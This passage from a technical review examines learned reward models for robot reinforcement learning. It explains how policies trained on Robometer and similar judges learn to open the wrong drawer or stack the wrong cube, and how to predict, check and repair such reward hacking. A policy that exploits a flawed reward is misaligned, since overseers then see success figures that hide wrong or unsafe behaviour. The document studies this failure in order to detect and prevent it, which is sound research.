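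Luo and colleagues tested what Robometer recognised by scoring the same rollouts again with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell to nearly zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than attempts that opened the top one (0.60). Robometer detected that a robot was opening a drawer, but not whether it was the right drawer. RoboReward made the same mistake.

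This is compatible with Robometer's clean record on the bowl task. Its training includes videos paired with the instruction for a different task, and a model can learn to reject most of those by recognising the kind of action. But recognising the action isn't enough to distinguish between two drawers in one cabinet, which differ only in position. Luo and colleagues recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

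A reward model with low average prediction error can still lead to high *regret*, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, for this point. Suppose a model scores 99% of its test recordings perfectly and gives the remaining 1%, which are worthless, a full score of 1.0. Its average error is only 0.01, but a policy that learns to produce the worthless outcome every time earns the maximum estimated reward and no true reward. Training has made that outcome far more common than it was in the recordings used to measure the error.

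Under Robometer, success rose from 17.2% to 27.4%, but wrong-object failures also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0%, while other failures fell from 68.7% to 47.6%. Developers usually expect to catch reward hacking when true success falls as the estimated reward rises, so they would have missed it here. In the second experiment, Luo and colleagues compared each test situation before and after training. Of the other failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. An evaluation that records only success or failure misses this second change, even though opening the wrong drawer may be worse for someone who lives with the robot than fumbling at the right one.

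### Which outcomes become more frequent

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard model of reinforcement learning. Suppose training looks for the policy π that maximises

(average reward under π) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the initial policy, and KL measures how far the distribution of rollouts has moved away from it. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started. If Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the initial policy's rollouts, one can rewrite the expression as

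β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π_β), where π_β(rollout) = π₀(rollout) · e^(r/β) / Z

Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π_β. The optimal policy therefore produces the same rollouts as before, but with each one's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Adding this up over all rollouts with a given outcome c gives the outcome's new share:

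new share of c = old share of c · (average of e^(r/β) within c) / (average of e^(r/β) over all rollouts)

When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula becomes

change in share ≈ (old share) · (mean reward of c − mean reward of all rollouts) / β

An outcome therefore becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean. It doesn't have to beat success. The published figures for the drawer task work out like this, with the mean for other failures following from the rest:

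| Outcome | Initial share | Mean reward | Compared with overall mean of 0.32 | Change in share for β = 1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +0.32 | +5.5 |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | +0.29 | +4.1 |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | −0.14 | −9.6 |

The many low-scoring failures lower the mean score so much that both other outcomes score well above it. Training makes the ordinary failures less likely and any higher-scoring outcome more likely. Robometer gives the two drawers almost the same score.

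A fuller version of the calculation reweights the individual rollouts until their mean reward has risen as much as it did in training. It predicts that success will rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, Luo and colleagues measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 points, so the predicted direction is right but the rise in wrong-object failures is somewhat underestimated. PPO limits its updates differently from the formula, and it can also create behaviour that the initial policy never showed, which no reweighting can predict.

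In the stacking task, the robot had to put the target, a bright red cube, on a wooden block, with a second cube beside it as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position and largely ignored its colour, so stacking the decoy more often means stacking the target less often. Decoy stacks therefore become more frequent if they score higher than target stacks, whatever the overall mean is.

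Robometer happened to prefer stacks made from the second position. Luo and colleagues used this to make predictions before training:

| Position of the target | Decoy colour | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nearly the same red | More frequent | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Nearly the same red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| First | Nearly the same red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

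All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, a reward for actually stacking the target removed the wrong-object stacks, so the increase in them again came from Robometer. In the other two arrangements, training on Robometer raised success to between 84% and 88%. With the same robot and cubes, Robometer thus produced a very good or very bad policy depending on where each cube stood.

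The result also shows that a correct prediction depends on choosing the right comparison. In the second arrangement, wrong-object stacks scored 0.52 on average, well above the mean of 0.34 for all rollouts. The rule from the drawer task would therefore have wrongly predicted an increase in these stacks.

### When success falls

Stronger optimisation on the drawer task does not necessarily favour success, because scores vary within each outcome and, when β is small, e^(r/β) grows so steeply with r that only the highest scores matter. It would eventually favour success if every success scored exactly 0.64 and every wrong-object failure exactly 0.61.

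Suppose all successes score 0.64, but half of the wrong-object failures score 0.90 and the other half 0.32. Their mean is still 0.61. With other failures at 0.18, the formula gives these shares:

| Strength of optimisation (1/β) | Success | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| 5 | 33% | 53% | 13% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

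At first, successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, and ordinary failures become rarer. Later, the wrong-object failures with the highest scores displace everything else, including the true successes, which is the familiar form of reward hacking. A developer who sees the success rate double may be seeing the first stage of the same process.

Luo and colleagues observed the collapse in a more restricted experiment. They froze the diffusion policy and trained only a small selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise patterns as the policy's starting point. They ran this twice with GRPO and Robometer's reward, using 64 test rollouts for each evaluation. In the first run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and successes fell from 12 to 4. In the second, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 and successes fell from 10 to 4. With the true reward, the same selectors reached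 54 and 58 successes, so good noise patterns were available.

Across both tasks, two algorithms and two reward models, 11 of 20 such selector runs clearly increased wrong-object failures. There was no clear increase in any of the six drawer runs with LIV, an older model that compares the final image with the instruction.

### Checking a reward before training

Because the rule uses only rollouts of the initial policy, a developer can apply it before any training:

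1. Run the initial policy on a set of test situations.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they compete with.

The check took 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Luo and colleagues applied it to nine combinations of task, initial policy and reward, in seven cases before training. It flagged five, and in all five, training with the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than training with the true reward, by 5 to 69 points. In the other four, the learned reward produced no more of these failures than the true reward. The check was also more informative than accuracy. Across the drawer selectors trained on Robometer, the change in wrong-object failures had a correlation of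 0.80 with the gap between the mean score of those failures and the overall mean, but 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

On the physical arm, Robometer's scores for the initial policy averaged 0.59 on wrong-object failures, 0.34 on successes and 0.10 across all trials. The check would have flagged a problem there too. Without a simulator to label the outcomes, a person has to watch the videos, which is feasible for 120 attempts. A robot with no oracle therefore needs a person to fill that role for a while before it can safely learn without one.

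The person also has to know which failures to look for. This check would have missed the hand in front of the camera if nobody had thought to make that a category, or if the initial policy had never put the hand there. Deciding which rollouts compete takes some understanding of how the policy chooses, as the stacking task shows. The nine successful predictions come from only two tasks and three initial policies, so they are not fully independent.

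### Scoring the scene with the other objects put back

When the check flags a reward, training in smaller steps only delays the problem, because wrong-object failures under Robometer increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". This made the problem worse because Robometer gives attempts on the middle drawer high scores under both instructions.

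The fix removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each rollout, the simulator restores the state behind each of the eight images that Robometer receives. It returns every object the instruction does not name to its initial position, renders the images again and passes them to Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer and the instruction did not name that drawer, the new images show the robot beside an unchanged cabinet.

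This lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes kept nearly the same score. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where wrong-object stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained in simulation on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. The two sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

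Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement comes from the reset. A cruder rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. Training on this rule cut successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer at least that far.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that stores the position of every object. A camera in a kitchen can't produce a picture of the same moment with the upper drawer closed again. Robots could still benefit if developers use the repaired reward before deployment, as in the physical trials. For learning after deployment, Luo and colleagues tested a separate success classifier, trained on 384 drawer rollouts with outcome labels. When they used it as the reward for the second starting policy, success rose by 15.8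 points with no increase in wrong-object failures. On a physical robot, people would have to supply the outcome labels.

Putting back the objects that the instruction doesn't name also corrects only one kind of error. If the robot holds a nut above its peg, the reset would leave the nut in the gripper because the instruction names it, and the judge could still accept the attempt. The reset could also make the reward model score a scene that cannot exist. If a robot has to push an unnamed pot aside to reach a knob, the new images would show the pot back in the way, perhaps overlapping with the robot's arm.

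## Errors that feed back into later training

A policy can exploit a reward model that never changes, as it did with Robometer on the drawers. Training for many rounds adds other problems. As the policy improves, it reaches situations where nobody has tested the estimator. Attempts that the estimator wrongly accepted become training data, and the policy keeps the behavior it learned from them even if developers later repair the estimator. If the estimator also trains on those attempts, it may learn to treat them as correct.

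### Retraining only on accepted attempts

In the simplest multi-round method, a success detector accepts some of the robot's attempts, and the policy trains on those by imitation before the next round. Suppose a robot has to put soup in a basket. At first, 20% of its attempts are correct, 20% put tomato sauce in the basket instead, and 60% make no progress. The detector accepts 90% of the correct attempts, 80% of the wrong-object attempts and 5% of the rest. If the retrained policy reproduces the accepted attempts in the same proportions, then

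new share of an outcome = old share × its acceptance rate / overall acceptance rate

In the first round, the detector accepts 370 of 1,000 attempts. Of these, 180 are correct, 160 involve the wrong can and 30 show no progress, so about 43% of the new training data shows the wrong can.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong object | No progress | Accepted by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20% | 20% | 60% | 37% |
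| After one round | 49% | 43% | 8% | 79% |
| After two rounds | 56% | 44% | 0.5% | 85% |
| After three rounds | 59% | 41% | 0.03% | 86% |

After three rounds, the robot would record a success rate of 86%, but the true rate would be 59%. Most of the improvement comes in the first round, which removes most of the useless attempts. After that, the ratio of correct attempts to wrong-object attempts grows by a factor of only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 per round, and the robot would still choose the wrong can 24% of the time after ten rounds.

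The outcome depends heavily on how often the detector accepts the wrong can:

| Wrong-object attempts accepted | Correct after three rounds | Correct after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 59% | 76% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 46% | 37% |

In the last row, true success rises from 20% to 47% in two rounds and then slowly declines. Errors on attempts without progress matter much less. If the detector accepted 30% of those attempts instead of 5%, they would still make up only 6% of attempts after three rounds.

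The ratio of the acceptance rates determines which outcome becomes more common. A stricter detector that accepted 45% of correct attempts and 40% of wrong-object attempts would produce almost the same split as the original detector, but the robot would need about twice as many attempts to collect the same amount of data.

The effects of wrongly rejecting good attempts also compound. Suppose a robot picks up a pot by its handle half the time and by its body the other half. Both methods work, but the detector accepts 90% of the handle grasps and 45% of the body grasps. After three rounds of training on accepted attempts, the robot grasps the body only one time in nine, and it is losing a method it may need when something blocks the handle. There is related evidence from language models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models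 trained repeatedly on their predecessors' text lose rare content first, although no judge selected the text in that study.

### When an estimator trains on its own verdicts

Now suppose developers train a new detector on the first 1,000 attempts, using the old detector's judgments as labels. If the new detector can't distinguish between wrong-object attempts, it learns from the labels that each has a 0.8 probability of success. With a cutoff of 0.5, it then accepts all of them. By the same reasoning, it accepts every correct attempt and rejects every attempt without progress.

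Retraining has therefore removed the errors that the old detector made less than half the time, but the new detector always makes the error that the old one made more than half the time. From the second round on, when the new detector is in use, 53% of attempts are correct and 47% use the wrong can. The percentages stay there because the detector counts every attempt as a success. With the old detector, the policy would have continued to improve slowly.

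If the old detector had accepted only 40% of wrong-object attempts, the same retraining would have made every attempt correct from the second round on. The new detector would report 100% success in both cases, so a developer needs some true labels to tell them apart. T²VLA carries a similar risk because its policy selects its own most confident attempts as later examples.

A frozen estimator can't be trained on its own errors in this way, and its scores remain comparable from round to round. But it may be less accurate on the next policy's attempts than on the current one's.

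### Detectors that go stale

Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCoEvo*, measured that loss directly in three simulated benchmarks. A language-model agent studied a policy's failed attempts, grouped them by cause and wrote a detection program for each cause. It also wrote programs that recovered from the failures, and the policy trained on the successful recoveries. The researchers then ran the old detectors on the improved policy's failures:

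| Benchmark | Policy's success, before → after | Failures correctly identified, first policy | Same detectors, improved policy | Revised detectors, improved policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 23% → 29% | 97% | 54% | 96% |
| RoboTwin | 79% → 90% | 94% | 60% | 93% |
| RoboCasa | 79% → 88% | 94% | 72% | 94% |

Detection dropped the most on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of long household tasks, even though the policy gained only six points there. A policy that gets further into a task fails in new places. In the canning task, for example, the robot took the jar out of the cabinet more reliably but then failed to open it.

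A learned reward model may become outdated more slowly than these detectors. The agent wrote each detector for one kind of failure, so the detector would inevitably miss new kinds, whereas a model trained on many tasks may recognise some failures that were not in its training data. The detectors also read object positions from the simulator, which had already determined that the attempts had failed, so they only had to identify the cause. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a policy's failures can change, but not how often an outdated reward model would classify the new failures as successes.

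### Correcting the reward model once

In *SARM2* (June 2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues adapted their reward model once to the policy's own attempts and then froze it for the rest of training, a middle course between a frozen estimator and a continually updated one. The model, also called SARM2, first classifies the robot's action as one of 21 types, such as picking up, folding or wiping. It then uses that classification to estimate what fraction of the task remains.

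For the adaptation, people watched about 100 attempts by the imitation-trained policy, divided them into segments and marked each segment as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. This took two to three hours. The researchers chose this policy, the weakest, because its attempts contained the widest range of failures. They also mixed in half of the original training data to keep the model from overfitting to the new labels.

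The labels were useful in a task of wiping a small whiteboard. The policy sometimes held the board by the lower bar of its stand, so every stroke tilted the board. No demonstration contained this grasp. The board still got cleaner, so an estimator based only on the letters would have rewarded the grasp. The annotators marked these segments as adjustment, which earned no reward, and after training the policy no longer used the grasp.

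The training loop, SPIRAL, leaves the VLA model's weights unchanged and trains a small network that corrects its actions. In each round, the robot makes 50 to 100 attempts, the frozen reward model scores every step, and the correcting network trains on the scores together with a single success reward for each episode. An operator resets the scene and watches for danger. Chen, Zheng and colleagues compared three sources of reward on a physical two-armed robot, all starting from the same policy:

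| Reward during three rounds | Folding flat shorts | Folding crumpled shorts | Cleaning a whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Success recorded by a person | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Robometer, adapted to the same tasks and labelled attempts | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

The paper concludes that the quality of the reward model limits how far the loop can improve a policy. Each cell covers only 12 or 20 trials, so no single column is strong evidence. But over all 44 trials per reward model, SARM2 led to 38 successes and Robometer to 28, a difference of 23 percentage points with a margin of error of about 17. That margin doesn't include variation between training runs.

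A reward model's mistakes can't explain the lack of improvement with human verdicts, because those verdicts came from a person. Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute it to how little information a single verdict provides about an attempt in which flattening the shorts alone takes about three minutes. A useful reward has to be detailed as well as accurate. SARM2 often failed to detect whether crumpled shorts had become flatter.

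Success with SARM2 rose in every round, so freezing the model did no visible harm over three rounds. In a separate test, the model correctly sorted 33 of 36 shorts-folding attempts and 30 of 36 whiteboard attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. Those attempts came from policies trained by imitation, so the test doesn't show whether the model was still as accurate on the much better policies at the end of the loop.

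### Updating the estimator with outside evidence

Dynamics-Guided Action Correction, the method in *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), updates a value model in every round to predict how well an attempt will turn out. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and the value model trains on both kinds. Its training target t steps before the end is γᵗ for a success and −γᵗ for a failure, so the target gets closer to +1 or −1 as the attempt nears its end.

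The method then searches for better actions in the failed attempts:

1. It finds a moment in a successful attempt that looks similar and has a similar value.
2. It uses that moment to generate several alternative actions for the failed situation.
3. A second model predicts what each action would lead to.
4. The value model scores the predictions, and the policy trains on the highest-scoring action.

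The average success rate on five physical tasks rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after one round and 85.3% after two, with 20 new attempts per task in each round. No task's success rate fell in the second round.

The researchers checked the value model's choices on the robot itself. They recreated 30 failed situations and tried the highest-, middle- and lowest-ranked action in each, letting the original policy take over after each action. The robot recovered 19 times after the highest-ranked action, 10 times after the middle one and once after the lowest. They point out that this check was necessary because the value model chose the corrections, so its own scores can't be used as evidence that they work.

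Poorly chosen corrections could have made the policy worse. With the same attempts and candidate actions, the policy succeeded in 85.3% of trials when trained on the top-ranked actions, 52.0% when trained on random ones, and 48.0% when trained on the lowest-ranked. Without any corrections, it succeeded in 62.7%. Each figure comes from 75 trials, so the gap between random choices and no corrections could be due to chance, but the advantage of the top-ranked actions is too large for that.

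The method still produced some bad corrections. In eight of the 37 failed attempts that the researchers examined, the robot had changed the scene so much that the task could no longer succeed. The method produced training corrections for 18% of the images in these eight attempts, and they made up about 7% of all corrections. The policy learns from these errors, but they don't become success labels for the next value model, because people provide those labels. The study doesn't compare the updated value model with one frozen after the first round, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from updating.

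An estimator can also adapt without any verdict on the attempt. In the method of Ziakas and Russo (2025), in *VITA*, an image and text encoder stays frozen, as does the final layer that outputs progress. Between them is a small module that takes one training step for every camera image. If zₜ is the encoded image and instruction, the module f trains to reduce

‖f(P_K zₜ) − P_V zₜ‖²

where P_K and P_V are fixed matrices that turn zₜ into two different versions of itself. The module thus learns to predict one version from the other. Before deployment, the developers choose the matrices and the module's starting weights so that this step also improves the progress estimate. The changes accumulate during a recording and serve as a memory of earlier images.

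VITA learned from about 3,000 demonstrations by one robot in a toy kitchen. On ten sets of recordings, most of them with new tasks, surroundings or robots, its estimates correlated with the order of the images at 0.49 to 0.82. An ordinary recurrent network with the same encoder did better on four of the ten sets, so updating parameters isn't clearly better than a conventional memory. Policies trained with VITA's estimates on recorded data from ten simulated tasks scored 0.815, compared with 0.779 for policies trained with the simulator's graded reward, but the confidence intervals overlap.

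VITA doesn't label its own estimates as correct, so it avoids the majority effect in the detector example. But its update doesn't use any information about whether the robot succeeded, so it may adapt to a new kitchen and still score an empty gripper over the basket as progress. Ziakas and Russo did not test VITA with a policy that learns from its estimates, and they warn that changing an estimator at every step may be unsafe during deployment.

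### Storing attempts instead of training on them

Errors can feed back even when no parameters change. *Retrieve-then-Steer* keeps the policy frozen and stores parts of earlier attempts in a memory. In a similar situation later on, it retrieves the stored actions, averages them and mixes the result with noise, and the policy generates its next movement from that mixture. VLAC decides which attempts to store, using the same running total as EVOLVE-VLA and one example video per task. On the ten long LIBERO tasks, success in simulation depended on what the memory contained:

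| Contents of the memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.4% |
| Every attempt | 87.6% |
| Attempts that VLAC accepted, in full | 91.8% |
| Attempts that VLAC accepted, up to their highest estimated progress | 94.4% |
| True successes, cut in the same way | 94.8% |

Storing every attempt clearly lowered success, although the policy failed in fewer than one attempt in ten. The failed attempts caused only part of the drop. Accepted attempts also lowered success slightly when stored in full, probably because they included useless movements after the robot reached the goal. Storing only the accepted attempts raised success by 4.2 points compared with storing everything, and cutting each one off at its highest estimated reward added another 2.6. The remaining gap of 0.4 points to true labels is small enough to be chance.

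VLAC was much less accurate than an oracle. In the paper's test, only 67.6% of its verdicts were correct. Of the attempts it accepted, 97.0% were real successes, but it recognised only 67.8% of all successes. These figures imply that about 94% of the test attempts were successes and that VLAC accepted roughly a third of the failures. If a policy succeeded only 20% of the time, the same error rates would mean that about two-thirds of the attempts stored in memory were failures.

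One advantage of a memory over training is that developers can delete a bad entry. In a run of 300 attempts to put moka pots on a stove, the memory held at most 3,500 entries and discarded the oldest first. The cumulative success rate rose, then levelled off without declining. A false success would eventually drop out of such a memory, unless it had already led to similar attempts that VLAC also accepted.

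### Declines over several rounds

Some robot policies have deteriorated while training on their own rewards. In simulation, several versions of T²VLA collapsed within 100 epochs, and Ghasemipour and colleagues saw success peak and then fall when practice went on too long. The reward model in the second case was frozen, so it can't have caused the decline by learning from its own errors.

Policies can also get worse when the training signal doesn't come from the robot's own reward estimates. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated arm trained on corrections from a safety module that had the exact positions of all objects. On one task, the success rate peaked in the second of five rounds, then fell and partly recovered, staying above its starting level. In another test, it dropped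 from 86% after the first round to 70% after the second. Each update had to pass a check that measured prediction error and how far the actions had moved from the original policy's, but not the success rate.

*F4R* (2026) reports that success at placing a cup on a coaster fell from 60% to 50% after one round of training on failures, then rose to 90% after the next. The paper suggests that the first update exposed or introduced failures that its training data didn't cover. Success at another task rose from 65% to 100% in the same round as the drop, so an average over tasks would have hidden the drop, and it could hide the loss of a safe behavior in the same way.

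Correct outcomes don't guarantee good training data. When Qi and colleagues had a separate agent work out a recovery for each failure, training on the results cut a policy's success rate at picking up trash from 42.5% to 20%. They attribute the drop to similar failures receiving very different solutions. With one shared recovery program for each kind of failure, the success rate rose to 50%.

These loops ran for two to five rounds, which may be too few to reveal a slow drift. In the soup example where the wrong can is accepted 95% of the time, the policy is still more than twice as good after three rounds as it was at the start. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a much longer run of 123 rounds in simulation, in which a coding agent rewrote the robot's skills and kept each change that passed a set of tests. Accepted changes kept accumulating, but the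 robot never completed its main task of putting condiments on the top shelf of a fridge.

Errors in the agent's records carried over into later rounds, although the agent did not train a reward model. For much of the run, the system misfiled some of the agent's requests for new perception models and recorded them as failed attempts, although nobody had tried them. The agent then read this history and did not repeat the requests. On a simpler task, the simulator sometimes counted a success when the robot's placing step had failed and the object then fell into the sink by accident.

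To address this, Wang recorded whether each idea had been tested and rejected, was still pending or had never been run. Developers of a learning robot could similarly mark which accepted attempts a person or separate sensor had confirmed. If they later found that the estimator had accepted the wrong can, they could check the unconfirmed attempts in the training data first.

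## Learning on physical robots: resets, safety and independent measurement

A robot that scores its own attempts may still need a person to put the objects back between attempts. A simulator restores the starting scene instantly, but a physical robot has to continue from wherever the last attempt left things. In the LanguageTable trials, for example, an operator put back fallen blocks and shuffled the boards. A robot could learn to reset the scene itself, but retrieving an object after a failed attempt can be harder than the original task.

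### Choosing a task that fits the scene

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) avoids most resets by changing the task instead of the scene. Its system, FIND, controls a physical arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a stand to hang the mug on. The eight tasks form four pairs in which each task undoes the other, such as opening and closing the drawer, so a success at one sets up the other. After each attempt, a general vision-language model receives an image of the table and selects from a fixed list the tasks that are now possible.

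Among the possible tasks, FIND favours those at which the robot has recently done badly. If pᵢ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at task i, the task gets the weight

wᵢ = max(ε, 1 − pᵢ)

and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all possible tasks. Suppose the robot can either open the drawer, at which it succeeds 90% of the time, or hang up the mug, at which it succeeds 40% of the time. The weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so it practises with the mug about 86% of the time. The small minimum weight ε keeps mastered tasks in rotation, which lets the system notice if the robot gets worse at them.

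The same vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also judges the attempts. It receives the instruction with one image from before the attempt and one from after it, and returns success or failure. This verdict is the robot's only reward. The earlier image helps the judge check that the attempt caused the result. If the judge received only the final image, a robot told to close an already closed drawer could be rewarded for doing nothing.

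The policy is π₀.₅, which Fang and colleagues first trained on 50 demonstrations of each task and then froze. A small network learns to correct its actions:

a = clip(a_base + α · Δa)

Here a_base is the frozen policy's action, Δa is the correction, and α limits the size of the correction. The network's corrections start at zero, so at first the robot behaves as before. A critic, trained on the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, predicts how well the original and corrected actions would turn out. The robot uses the correction only if the critic predicts a gain above a set threshold.

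Averaged over five training runs, success on the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. People judged 20 test attempts per task in each run, so the final figure is based on 800 attempts. The policy improved much less when Fang and colleagues removed either the task weighting or the critic's check on corrections. This is good evidence that a physical robot can improve without human reward labels during practice, at least when it starts with a policy that already succeeds about half the time.

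FIND reduced the number of resets but still needed a person nearby. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, someone had to restore the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. The robot had dropped an object in an awkward position 21 times, jammed objects together 7 times and pushed something out of reach twice. Its longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. Most of these failures left objects in positions that the training data hardly covered, so the frozen policy couldn't recover.

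The method also depends on tasks that undo each other. A robot that puts a cube in a bowl can take it out and try again, but slicing fruit can't be undone, so the robot needs new fruit to keep practicing.

### How much a perfect test of the judge proves

Before the training runs, Fang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 100 pairs of images, and it judged all of them correctly. Four other models scored between 95% and 98%. A perfect score doesn't rule out an error rate as high as about 3%, because a judge with that error rate would still get 100 independent pairs right about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

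The limit on false positives is looser, because only failed attempts can produce them. If half of the pairs showed failures, the test would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 6%. At FIND's starting success rate of 55%, about 5% of the attempts accepted by a judge with that rate would be false successes. That share would be much larger on a task at which the robot rarely succeeds.

The test also used a fixed set of images, whereas training can make a judge's rare errors common. The tasks offered few chances for the wrong-object failures that Robometer and RoboReward scored incorrectly, because the table had only one drawer and one mug, and any cube counted for "put a cube into the bowl".

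The training runs offer a better check. At the end of training, the judge's estimate of the robot's recent success rate averaged 70.4%, close to the 71.9% that people found in the separate test attempts. If the policy had learned to fool the judge on a large scale, the judge's figure should have been well above the human one. But the averages can be close even when many of the judge's verdicts are wrong. For example, if 720 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, a judge that rejected 50 of those successes and accepted 35 failures would report a success rate of 70.5%.

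A false success in FIND also affects which tasks the robot practises. If the judge keeps marking failed attempts to hang up the mug as successes, the task's recorded success rate rises and its weight falls, so the robot gets less practice at a task it can't do.

### What people still do for a fleet

Two projects with many robots reached higher success rates than FIND, but they relied on more human help. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots. Four of the eight tasks involved restocking shelves and coolers in a grocery store. The other four, such as making tea or fruit juice, took three to five minutes each. Every attempt ended with a success or failure label, which gave a reward of 1 or 0. Operators took over when they thought an attempt needed correcting, and the policy's training data included their actions.

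The system used these labels to learn a value function, which can work like a progress estimator. In one recording of a successful tea-making attempt, the predicted value tended to rise as the robot completed the main steps. The value function predicts a range of possible outcomes instead of a single number, and when the prediction is uncertain, training uses a more cautious figure from that range. On the long tasks, this approach raised the average score to 0.91, from 0.78 with a conventional value function.

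After four hours of practice, about 60 robot-hours in total, the average score across eight tasks was 0.95. A policy trained only by imitation scored 0.76. Reinforcement learning on earlier recordings had already raised the score to 0.88, so practice during deployment accounts for less than half of the difference. For long tasks, human evaluators gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0 points. These scores differ from success rates, since an attempt that failed one of six steps could still score 0.83.

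Wang and colleagues compared their method with RECAP, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025 with its VLA model π∗₀.₆. RECAP trains a value function on recorded attempts and uses it to estimate how much better or worse each action was than expected. The policy receives this estimate as an extra input during training, so developers can later set that input to get better actions. RECAP collects data and trains in separate rounds. Wang and colleagues' own version of RECAP, trained on the robots' unaided attempts, scored 0.85.

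*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 robots and needed no human corrections once practice began. Operators still marked each attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for danger. The policy learned by imitating the robots' successful attempts. For each failure, the system took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the attempt ended, searched for similar moments in successful attempts and trained the policy more often on the actions around those moments.

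The results come from 120 test attempts per task, on two robots that had not supplied any training data:

| Task | Robots in training | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

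After the practice in the table, the trained policies succeeded in 97.3% of attempts on average, compared with about 81% for people steering the same kind of robot by remote control. People had also done much of the teaching. Policies trained only on demonstrations averaged 36.3%, and human corrections raised this to 81.0% before the practice began.

Correct labels did not guarantee improvement. On phone packaging, training with the full method on 16 robots raised success from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the policy trained on all successful attempts equally, without using the failures to choose among them, success fell to 64.2%. The paper's version of RECAP, which did use human corrections, reached 75.0%. With only eight robots, even the full method made the policy worse on two tasks. A robot that gets worse while learning from its own rewards may have a problem with its data or training algorithm,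 even if the rewards are accurate.

Larger fleets generally did better, but each robot practised for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also collected more data. The experiment can't separate the benefit of more robots from the benefit of more attempts.

FIND replaced the human judge and most resets, whereas the 96-robot fleet replaced only the corrections. During one day of training, all 96 robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch. A technical fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but these faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time.

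### Safeguards during practice

A learning robot has to try actions whose results it can't fully predict, and outside a simulator those actions can crush an object, damage the robot or hurt someone. A reward for task success doesn't measure these dangers. FIND's judge could give the same verdict to a robot that closes a drawer gently and one that slams it, because the before and after images would look similar in both cases. Wang and colleagues list the lack of an explicit safety model as a limitation of their method.

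The simplest safeguard is to limit how far learning can change an action, as FIND does. This works if the original policy is safe and small changes to its actions are safe too. But moving the gripper an extra centimetre may knock over a nearby glass, and a series of small corrections can bring the arm into situations the original policy never reached. FIND's critic adds little protection against such accidents because it learns to predict task success. If it rejects a correction, the robot uses the original action, which may also be dangerous.

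Another approach gives dangerous events a cost and limits the expected total:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

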